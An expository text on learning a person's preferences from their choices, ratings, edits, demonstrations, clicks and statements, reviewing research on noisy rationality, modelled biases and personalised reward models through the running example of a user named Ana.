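To infer what a person wants from their choices, a designer has to add a normative assumption, usually about the planner, which is how the person turns preferences into choices. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which underlies the Bradley-Terry formula.

With an assumption of this kind, choices can reveal a great deal. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study a person who chooses between randomly drawn pairs of options. They assume that the person picks the preferred option more than half the time, but not that anyone knows how often errors occur. They don't even require transitive preferences. Their method looks for the preference that disagrees least with the observed choices, and they prove that it converges on the true one as choices accumulate. They do have to exclude broad regions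 of indifference, because a person who is indifferent between everything could have made any choices at all. (This is the Ana who wants nothing.)

However, the "more than half the time" assumption already implies that she prefers the crisps, because she takes them every evening. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats errors as random can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value, because the person makes the same error every time.

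The formula for noisy rationality can also be interpreted in two ways. Economists usually assume that the person always takes the best option but has passing tastes that the observer cannot see. Other researchers treat the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities as the machine-learning version. Suppose Ana books the direct flight 73 times in 100. On the economists' view, the other 27 bookings were right for her on the day and the assistant should have made them too, but if they were errors, it should have warned her. The assistant cannot tell from any booking record which view is correct. This ambiguity arises in the standard model, without an unusual assumption such as a reversed planner.

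### Writing the biases into the model

A designer can instead specify which biases people have and estimate those biases together with people's preferences. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which people value an outcome less the longer it is delayed, with the value falling steeply at first and then more gradually. In their model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias.

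Suppose k is 1 for Ana. Crisps give her 8 at once and nothing later. Fruit gives her 4 at once and 6 one step later, when she feels better for having eaten it. Fruit is worth more in total, 10 against 8. When she plans the evening five steps ahead, crisps count for 8/6, or 1.33, and fruit for 4/6 + 6/7, or 1.52, so she plans to eat fruit. At nine o'clock, crisps count for 8 and fruit for 4 + 6/2, or 7, so she chooses crisps.

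Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive person, who doesn't foresee this switch, from a sophisticated one, who does. Ana would keep buying fruit and throwing it away if she were naive, but would keep crisps out of the house if she were sophisticated. Their program takes many possible combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, level of random error and type (naive, sophisticated or without the bias), and calculates how probable each combination is given the observed actions.

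One study tested models of a diner's choices on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle bar and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one test, the diner went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoided the doughnuts. A model that did not account for temptation concluded that the diner preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model, which did account for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café.

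The closeness of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A share of people and a degree of confidence are different quantities, and with a margin of 7 points, 54% is compatible with an even split. Two other experiments give better support. In one, 120 people were told that the diner knew the area, and they rated explanations of single trips. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being told this. The three kinds of explanation that fitted best under the model were also the three that people wrote most often. These included false beliefs, for example that the diner had set out for the noodle bar without knowing that it was closed.

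But agreement with human judges shows only that the program interprets behaviour as people do. The diner was invented, so there was no real preference to find. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. They make the normative assumption that the undiscounted total represents what the person prefers and that discounting is a bias. Someone who thinks Ana has as much right to decide at nine o'clock as at four would use the same equations but call the crisps her preference.

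### Learning the bias instead

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner (how a person turns rewards into actions) from data. If the reward function for some tasks is known, researchers can train a neural network on the person's behaviour in those tasks, then use it to infer unknown rewards in others. They can also start the network close to noisy rationality and let it adapt to the person's behaviour.

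Shah and colleagues found that a learned planner could lead to better estimates than a wrong assumption about the bias. But a network only approximates planning, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network was much larger than the gain. Better networks may have reduced that loss since 2019. Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

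Studying a person's mistakes in a task with a stated goal would still require assumptions. Suppose Ana plays a budgeting game for points, and the assistant studies her mistakes. It has to assume that she was trying to win points rather than finish quickly. It also has to assume that she makes the same sort of mistakes when choosing snacks, where no one has told her what to aim for.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

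Any model of Ana's biases will be somewhat inaccurate, so it matters how much small inaccuracies distort the preferences inferred from her choices. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare how various biases affect inference. When the program knew which bias the simulated person had, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. A bias can help because a perfect chooser takes the direct flight whether it is slightly better or far better, while an imperfect chooser's mistakes can reveal how much better it is. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did.

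In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to notice. A program that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. If Ana only ever read the first page of flight results, an assistant would make the same error by concluding that she disliked the flights on page three.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct planner gives a very wrong reward function. They measured the distance between two planners by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For any set of observations with continuous actions, and any planner the designer assumes, a true planner could exist that is as close as one likes to the assumed one and still produces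 this large error. The squared error in the estimated reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions.

The proof relies on a contrived person. Suppose the assistant records that Ana ate 37.2 grams of crisps. Her true planner matches the one the assistant assumes, except that if she has some extreme set of tastes, it has a narrow spike in probability at exactly 37.2 grams. Those tastes are then the best explanation of the record, but the assistant misses them because its assumed planner lacks the spike. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

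They therefore added a condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an option that has become less attractive by comparison never becomes more attractive again. If Ana already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves that limit. The condition sounds mild, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

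Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. Small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the estimated reward. They also collected landings from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The estimated reward improved steadily as the assumed planner came closer to a model of these players. The test was narrow, however, because the unknown reward was just one number, the landing pad's position, and they pooled the ten players into one model.

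The theorem also assumes that behaviour determines a single reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not when the planner is unknown. The error in the theorem is the planner's error at the true reward function, which nobody can measure for Ana without already knowing what she wants. Accurate predictions cannot replace this measurement, because the reversed Ana in the table predicts Ana's choices perfectly.

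### What behaviour can identify if the planner is right

Suppose the designer accepts noisy rationality, with the person looking ahead. Rawat and Rust explain how much is still missing. Behaviour reveals only differences in the total value of actions, including their expected consequences:

ln(P(crisps) / P(fruit)) = Q(crisps) − Q(fruit)

Here Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow, on a scale set by the amount of noise. Ana may choose crisps because she likes the taste or because she thinks fruit at night will keep her awake. To tell which reason applies, the assistant has to know her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. With ten situations and three actions in each, her choice probabilities supply 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, her rewards, beliefs and discount factor together consist of 321 numbers.

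Economists usually assume a value for the discount factor and assume that people's beliefs are correct. They also fix the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation, for instance by setting the reward for eating nothing to 0. They can then calculate the remaining rewards from the choice probabilities. If the anchor's reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the calculated rewards are wrong and its predictions about new situations may be wrong too.

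For example, Ana goes to the market on Saturday and cooks fish that evening. The trip may be worth −1 to her and the dinner 5. Or the trip may be worth 4 and the dinner 0, with a loss of 5 if she lets the fish go off. If she values later rewards about as much as immediate ones, both versions give a total of 4 and predict the same choices at every step. The difference matters once the assistant can have fish delivered free. In the first version the delivered dinner is worth 5 to her, and in the second it is worth nothing and she misses a trip she enjoys.

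Such a change can also provide the missing evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards can be identified, up to a constant, by observing a person in two environments where the same actions have different enough effects. An assistant could therefore learn more from a few weeks with deliveries than from another year of market trips. However, the proof applies only if we already know how the person plans, and Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose ability to plan is limited.

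An observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs may be unable to predict its choices in a new setting, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied AI agents that choose optimally, have an observable measure of success and correctly predict the effects of their actions in familiar surroundings. They describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Two different models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far, but they imply opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. In a new setting, an observer can sometimes rule out certain actions and sometimes can't rule out any. The proof concerns AI agents, but an assistant that predicts what Ana will do in an unfamiliar city has the same problem, and she doesn't always choose optimally.

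### People seem to manage

Ana's friends would quickly interpret her choice of crisps. They might disagree about whether she would rather eat fruit, but none of them would suggest that she wants the opposite of everything she does. People infer one another's wants all day, from less evidence than an assistant has, and they often agree. So the theorem may seem to have little bearing on practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the observation and use it in their argument. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people who succeed must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, such as ideas about what people usually want and what counts as a lapse. The reply therefore gives good reason to think that suitable assumptions exist, but inference still needs them. In his later agenda, Armstrong tries to state these assumptions, starting from the comparisons people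 make in their heads.

A designer can use shared assumptions without writing them all down, for example through a language model that has learned from human writing how people explain behaviour. Such a system would reject the extreme pairs as quickly as Ana's friends do. It would be least reliable where people disagree, for instance about whether Ana's nightly packet of crisps is a weakness or one of the pleasures of her day. It might also apply a common view of snacks to someone who doesn't share it.

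Ana can tell the assistant which it is. But her answer is also behaviour, and in principle a planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. To believe her, the assistant has to assume that what she says after a moment's thought is usually evidence of what she prefers. That is a normative assumption too, but Ana can understand it and is unlikely to reject it.

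## Choosing the evidence: comparisons, ratings, edits, behaviour and statements

Ana's assistant can show her two dinner plans and ask which is better, or ask her to give a single plan a score out of five. It can look at how she edits a plan, copy what she does when she plans for herself, record what she clicks on, or ask her what she wants. Some of these methods take much more of her time than others, and each can mislead in a different way.

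### Every kind of evidence as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such evidence as choices made with noisy rationality. To interpret a choice, the designer has to specify the set of options the person chose from. The designer also needs a "grounding", which maps each option to an outcome that the utility function can score. The probability that the person picks option c is then

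P(c) = exp(β × u(g(c))) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × u(g(c′)))

where g(c) is the outcome that c stands for, u is its utility, and β is higher for people who make fewer errors. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In a comparison, the options are the two dinners on the screen, and each stands for itself. If Ana stops the assistant just before it books a flight, her options were to stop it or to say nothing, so the assistant learns that she would rather have no booking than this one. If she asks for "something light", her options were all the things she could have said. The phrase stands for every dinner it fits, so the formula uses the average utility of those dinners. Jeon and colleagues also count the way people leave things as evidence, such as shoes lined up by the door, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

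The same choice can be different evidence depending on the options. Suppose an assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to prefer omelettes to fish or fish to omelettes, in either case by 1 unit of utility. If she orders an omelette when both are on the menu, the probability that she prefers omelettes rises from 50% to 73%. If the fish has run out and the only alternative is soup, which is worth 1 unit less to her than whichever of the other two she likes less, the probability rises only to 55%. An assistant that didn't know the fish had run out would be far too confident that she prefers omelettes.

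In a comparison, the assistant knows which options the person chose between. For most other evidence it has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the estimate of her preferences worse. But one demonstration of a task can rule out more utility functions than one comparison, because the person picks one course of action over every other she could have taken.

If the system could ask unlimited questions, however, comparisons would be the best evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons narrows down the utility function more than demonstrations or corrections can. Ana's choices of dinner at home show how she ranks the dishes she can get there, and her choices abroad show how she ranks the dishes she can get abroad, but the system can learn how she ranks a dish from one place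 against a dish from the other only by asking her. The proof assumes that the person can compare any two courses of action and always answers without error, so it doesn't establish which method is best when Ana will answer only five questions.

### Comparisons and ratings

To make a comparison, Ana only has to look at two options and pick one, without explaining her taste or using a scale. But each answer carries little information, and reading the options takes time. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people $100 each to compare 100 pairs of short literary extracts and fill in a survey. The work could take two to five hours. Comparisons also can't show whether Ana likes either option, since she may prefer one hotel to another without wanting to stay in either.

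A rating can show that both hotels are bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings into the same scheme as comparisons by treating a rating as the choice of a number from a scale. But people use scales unevenly, and a five-point scale gives many options the same score.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them. Five experts judged each type of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697). Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings, though the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The researchers therefore used comparisons to order the paintings,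 and used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix what a 2 or a 4 meant.

Their figures measure agreement between experts, which matters less for an assistant with one user. Ana's ratings could differ from everyone else's and still be consistent with one another. But the way of asking can change which qualities people pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings of answers shown singly and in pairs, and the two sets implied inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. An assistant that mixes the two kinds should therefore record how it asked for each rating.

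A single score can also hide important flaws in an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusing to answer affected people's overall scores most, while factual errors and contradictions affected them much less. Ana may give an answer about visas five stars because it reads clearly, without knowing that the rule it gives is out of date.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters were all inconsistent to different degrees, with no separate groups of good and bad raters. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of unreliable ratings by excluding a few careless raters, and an assistant with one user has no other raters to rely on.

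### Edits to drafts

Ana edits a draft because she needs it to be right, so giving the system this evidence takes her no extra time. Her edits also show where the draft fell short. A system can treat the edited version as preferred to the draft, imitate the edited version, or turn the edit into a score for the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) found that none of the methods it analysed was always best, and that a combination worked best in two test domains.

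People often edit a draft because they have information the system lacks. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical visits in which an AI system listened to the conversation and drafted notes. They estimate that in more than 45% of edited notes, clinicians had added information that the system's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit. A model trained to reproduce that note learns to write down results that are not in its input.

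Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits on public hospital records, using each patient's actual discharge summary as a guide. Models trained on all the edits wrote summaries that were closer to the clinicians' versions but contained more unsupported claims. When the researchers removed the edits that added outside information or reflected one clinician's habits, they kept much of the improvement and avoided most of the unsupported claims.

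A personal assistant should keep the edits that reflect one person's habits, because it is trying to learn those habits. If Ana changes "Dinner with Marta, 19:00" to "Dinner with Marta, 20:00, her birthday", the assistant should store the birthday as a fact and not start adding birthdays to other dinners. If she cuts the restaurant's history from every plan, she probably prefers plans without it. Text she leaves unchanged is weaker evidence, because she may not bother to fix a clumsy sentence.

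### Demonstrations: do people want a car to drive as they do?

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a correction usually covers a few steps, whereas a demonstration can cover a whole task. Demonstrations are useful when a task is easier to do than to describe. But the assistant has to assume that people want the task done the way they do it themselves.

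*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. On a later day they sat as passengers while a simulated car drove parts of it in four styles: cautious, aggressive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs. The researchers also changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by its faults.

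Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more cautious style than their own, but they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they rated most like their own, but 46–67% failed to identify their actual style. Measured by how cautious the driving was, the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but the believed style correlated at only 0.40 with their actual one.

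The method may account for part of the 0.86. In the same interview, the students rated how much they liked each style and how similar it was to their own, so they may have called a style their own because they liked it. The sample was small, the simulator didn't move, and nobody could ask for a style outside the four. The preference for caution varied with the task. On one lane-changing task, some students drove more cautiously than the cautious car and still preferred the car's style. One of them complained that a car left too much room, though it was replaying that student's own driving. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that people misidentified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings.

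The framework of Jeon and colleagues helps explain the error. A system has the wrong set of options if it treats a driver's choice among ways of driving, made while in control of the car, as a passenger's choice among ways of being driven. Ana may dash to the airport every time she plans a trip herself and still want an assistant to leave her an extra half hour. The assistant can find out by showing her two itineraries.

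### Clicks, mouse movements and gaze

Passive behaviour takes Ana no effort, and there is plenty of it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. Search engines have long learned from clicks instead, but chatbot answers often contain nothing to click on.

Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 crowdworkers pointed and looked while using chatbots. The workers asked about topics such as ones they had heard of but didn't know well, and in 695 tasks they compared two answers side by side. A website logged the mouse position about ten times a second and used each worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. Models that used only the text predicted which answer people preferred about 55% of the time. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%.

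The real gain is probably smaller, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the answers they later tested on. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data was more useful than gaze for long answers, because people had to scroll through them, while the model relied more on gaze for short ones.

People who liked an answer tended to spend more time on it and read further. But some workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some hardly read at all. Ana might reread an answer about visas because it is confusing, or stop after one line because it contained what she needed. To interpret her scrolling, her assistant would first have to compare it with her judgments of answers. Even then, it would be measuring her attention, and a system that learns to hold attention can work against its user. Tracking someone's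 eyes is also intrusive, and Chang and colleagues worry that their results may encourage companies to do it without consent.

### What people say matters and what they reward

A system can learn as much from a short statement as from many choices. "No meat" rules out thousands of dishes, including ones Ana has never seen. Developers also let users describe the assistant they want, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether such descriptions match what people reward.

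The analysis uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI system reflect their values, be creative, be well written, be factual, present several viewpoints, be safe and be helpful. Each then held up to seven conversations with chatbots. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compares the scores that one person gave to different answers to the same message, so generous raters and easy questions don't distort the result.

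People rewarded features that the survey never mentioned. Length had the strongest effect, with answers one standard deviation longer scoring 5.6 points higher after allowing for other features and for which model wrote them. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.9 points, and refusals lowered them by 2.1. Cautionary phrases, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of safety, made almost no difference.

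The main question was whether someone who cared more about an attribute also gave it more weight when scoring answers. (The researchers compared each person's priorities with that person's own average, since many people had rated nearly everything as important.) They measured each attribute in three ways:

| Measure | What it captures, with safety as the example | Extra weight, in rating points, for people who gave the attribute more priority |
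|---|---|---|
| Text feature | How many cautionary phrases the answer contains | 0.00 |
| Combination of features | All 12 measured features, weighted by how well they predict whether people find an answer safe | 0.33 |
| Reputation of the model | How safe other participants found the answers of the model that wrote it | 0.85 |

The figures are averages over the seven attributes and show the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in priority. All three measures were in one statistical model. People's priorities were unrelated to their scores by the first measure but related by the third, although the effect is under one point on a 100-point scale.

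The main reason seems to be that most of the text features did not capture what people meant. It is hard to predict whether a reader will find an answer factual by counting names and numbers, or whether it will feel safe by counting warnings. Readers form these impressions from many things at once. For example, they found longer answers more factual. Someone who asks for "factual" answers is describing an impression, so the request matches other people's impressions better than a count of names and numbers.

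Model reputations also have a statistical advantage, because they average many people's judgements and so contain less noise. But reputations might only reflect which models were better in general. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with a reputation for something else, such as safety with creativity. The average effect was 0.93 when they tested reputation alone, and it fell to −0.06 with the mismatched pairs. So people who valued an attribute favoured models known for that attribute, not just models that were better in general.

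### Why requests about length were more useful

After each conversation, participants could also write comments. People whose comments on their other conversations asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they scored, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A one-standard-deviation shift towards asking for shorter answers lowered the weight by 0.78 points, about a seventh of its average. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. After accounting for these comments, the researchers found that people's relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length.

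A request like "Shorter, please" is useful evidence because the user makes it after reading real answers, and it is about length, which both the user and the system can see. "Be factual" is less specific, since a factual answer could be two lines or two pages long. If Ana tells her assistant only that she values honesty, it can't work out that she likes long answers with caveats.

The comments are imperfect evidence. Software rules identified the requests. An independent check suggested that about three quarters of the flagged comments were real requests, but that the rules missed around four fifths of all requests. The researchers also did not control which answers people saw, so someone may have asked for shorter answers because the models had been unusually wordy.

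Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. Their ratings of a reason such as "I chose it because it was factual" closely matched how factual they had found the answer, but had little relation to the answer's measurable features. An assistant that asks Ana why she picked a hotel may therefore learn what her impression truly was, but not that the photographs created it.

### Why personal information added so little

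Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would score higher in a conversation held out from training. A simple pooled model was right 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities never produced a detectable improvement, and adding demographic details and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Participants' comments and their past liking for particular models each produced that gain, but only the gain from comments was statistically distinguishable from zero. Replacing the simple pooled model with a better one that used no information about individuals added 1.11 points.

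People still varied in how much weight they gave to length, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Someone one standard deviation below the average hardly rewards length, while someone one standard deviation above gives it nearly twice the average weight. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to tell how much each of them valued length. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with such short histories, even if the differences between people are real.

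The better pooled model could learn from everybody's ratings, for instance that length matters more for some kinds of question, and its improvements applied to everybody. Each personal model had only a handful of noisy scores to learn from. (PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same people, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's data.) Ana, who asks her assistant dozens of questions a day, produces more conversations in a morning than most participants did in the whole study. More data should help, but the study found no clear improvement as people's short histories grew, so it can't be used to estimate how much. Her developers should first build the best pooled model they can, then check whether personal information improves on it.

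### Sixty readers

Chung and colleagues had more choices from each person. Their 60 readers first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. They then made 100 comparisons each, with three people judging each pair. Agreement was slight, at 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best method that used readers' survey answers reached about 62%. Chung and colleagues conclude that developers with the resources to train a model for each user should collect choices, and that even 15 may be enough.

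That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the round with the best test score. With only ten test pairs at a time, luck can raise the best score a lot. If the model guessed at random and the rounds were independent, its best round would score about 74% on average. Successive rounds of real training resemble one another, so luck adds less than that, but 75.8% is probably still too high. A simpler model, trained on the same readers' choices without picking the best round, scored about 62%, no better than the best method that used the survey.

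The survey's questions were broad. Knowing that a reader considers "rich characters" very important does little to predict which of two 150-word extracts she will like. As with the PRISM priorities, the weak result may be due more to the questions than to people not knowing their own tastes.

### Combining choices with words

When Ana picks a direct morning flight over an evening one with a change, she may care about the change, the time or both. More comparisons could separate the two, but it might be quicker to show her what the assistant has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to do this. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The system then scores each option on each dimension. After a person makes a choice, the system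 shows what it would infer about the most relevant dimensions, and the person can correct the inference.

The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A standard statistical method that produces unnamed dimensions did about as well on films, so names are not necessary for good predictions, but people can't correct a dimension without one.

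Corrections helped in three of the four tests. When people could keep or delete each inference, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. When they could choose a level from "prefer to skip" to "love", accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices.

In the films test, people preferred the summaries that included their corrections even when those summaries predicted their choices no better. Ana should be able to correct her profile, but her approval of it doesn't prove it is accurate.

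### Matching the evidence to the question

The right evidence depends on what the assistant is trying to find out. Starting with a person's statement of what they prefer and checking it against a few of their choices often takes the least effort.

| What the assistant needs to learn | Evidence to start with | Example with Ana | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm rule or a reason | A statement | "I eat fish but no meat" | She may leave out exceptions |
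| A visible feature, such as length or layout | A concrete request, then her edits | "Keep the reservations, drop the introduction" | She may mean only this answer |
| A broad quality, such as "trustworthy" | A statement, with examples she has judged | Two visa answers, and which one she trusts more | A word count or similar measure may miss what she means |
| A trade-off or a taste that is hard to describe | Comparisons | A direct flight for 250 euros or one change for 180 | The options may differ in other ways too |
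| Whether anything on offer is good enough | Ratings | Two stars for every hotel on the list | Her scale may shift with how the assistant asks |
| What a draft got wrong | Edits | She moves dinner to eight o'clock | She may know something the assistant doesn't |
| How to carry out a task | A demonstration, then a comparison | How she packs for a weekend | She may want the assistant to do it differently |
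| What she noticed or skipped | Clicks, scrolling and, with her consent, gaze | She never opens the restaurant's history | Attention is not the same as liking |

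## Estimating one person's preferences from a few answers

Ana has just started using an AI assistant. It has answered three of her questions, each with a short version and a long one. She picked the short version the first two times and the long version the third. The assistant now has to estimate which length she prefers.

Suppose users come in two types, with a weight of +1 or −1 on shortness, and the utility gap between the two versions is 1 for everyone. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people then pick the version that suits their type with probability 0.731. The probability of Ana's three choices is

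0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144 if she prefers short answers

0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053 if she prefers long ones

Her choices are therefore 2.7 times as probable if she prefers short answers. Bayes' rule multiplies the assistant's starting odds by this ratio. Even starting odds become 2.7 to 1, a 73% probability that she prefers short answers. Starting odds of 3 to 7, based on the 30% of the assistant's other users who prefer short answers, would give only 54%.

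Ana actually prefers long answers. People like her pick the short version at least twice in three tries about 18% of the time, so her misleading choices were ordinary bad luck. Taking other users' preferences into account kept the assistant from becoming fairly sure that she prefers short answers. But if 70% of those users had preferred short answers, the same three choices would have made it 86% sure that she did too.

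Using data from other users makes estimates more accurate on average, but only people with the majority preference benefit. Suppose 20% of users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, and the assistant acts on whichever preference is more probable after seeing three of a user's choices. If it ignores other users, it is right for 82% of people in each group. If it starts by assuming a 20% chance that the user prefers short answers, it concludes "short" only when all three choices are short. It is then right for 98% of the people who prefer long answers and 39% of those who prefer short ones, or 86% overall.

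Enough answers will outweigh any starting belief that gives the person's true preferences some chance. If only one user in 100 shares a person's taste, the assistant needs about ten answers, on average, to reach even odds that the person has that taste. Real tastes vary more than two types can describe, so practical methods need a more detailed description of each person. These methods differ in how they use other people's data to build it.

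### Weights on shared features

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of weighted sum as Barreto and colleagues, with a short list of weights, the user vector, for each person:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, each φ is a feature that a neural network computes from x and y, and the weights w are specific to one user. The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers' rewards as its input.

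Nobody has to name the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues fit the network and the past users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The best fit is not unique, because doubling a feature and halving everybody's weight on it, or mixing the features and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every prediction the same. The researchers therefore penalise large weights, which makes training more stable.

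For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. The penalty on large weights remains, and it works like a starting assumption that the user has no strong tastes until her answers show some.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a person's preferences if the system picks its questions well. With simulated users, a separate model for each person needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well. Using more than six features improved results little when each person gave 40 answers.

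They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, people chose between a standard GPT-4o answer and one adapted to their weights, and picked the adapted one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That is a good result from 15 comparisons, especially as the features came from simulated users. But the standard answer wasn't adapted to anyone, so part of the gain could come from changes that almost all the volunteers liked.

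### Ideal points

If one of the features is length itself, a weighted sum implies that longer is always better or always worse. Most people want an answer to be about the right length. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, handle this by giving each user an ideal point a, so that answers score higher the closer they come to it:

P(A over B) = h(distance²(B, a) − distance²(A, a))

where h turns a difference into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. To learn the ideal point from little data, they assume that it is a mixture of K prototypes that all users share:

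a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1

Suppose there are two prototypes, one at two sentences and one at ten. If Ana's weights are 0.25 and 0.75, her ideal answer has eight sentences. She prefers seven sentences to twelve, because seven is 1 away from her ideal and twelve is 4 away. (In the real method, a neural network places the answers in a space with many dimensions. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the request.)

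Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new users in a simplified version of PAL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the number of dimensions, N is the number of past users and m is the number of answers each person gives. Four times as many answers from Ana halve the second term, but they do nothing to the first, which depends on how well the system learned the prototypes from other people. The proof assumes that new users come from the same population as past ones. It also measures error against the best possible model of this kind, so it promises little to someone whom no mixture of prototypes fits.

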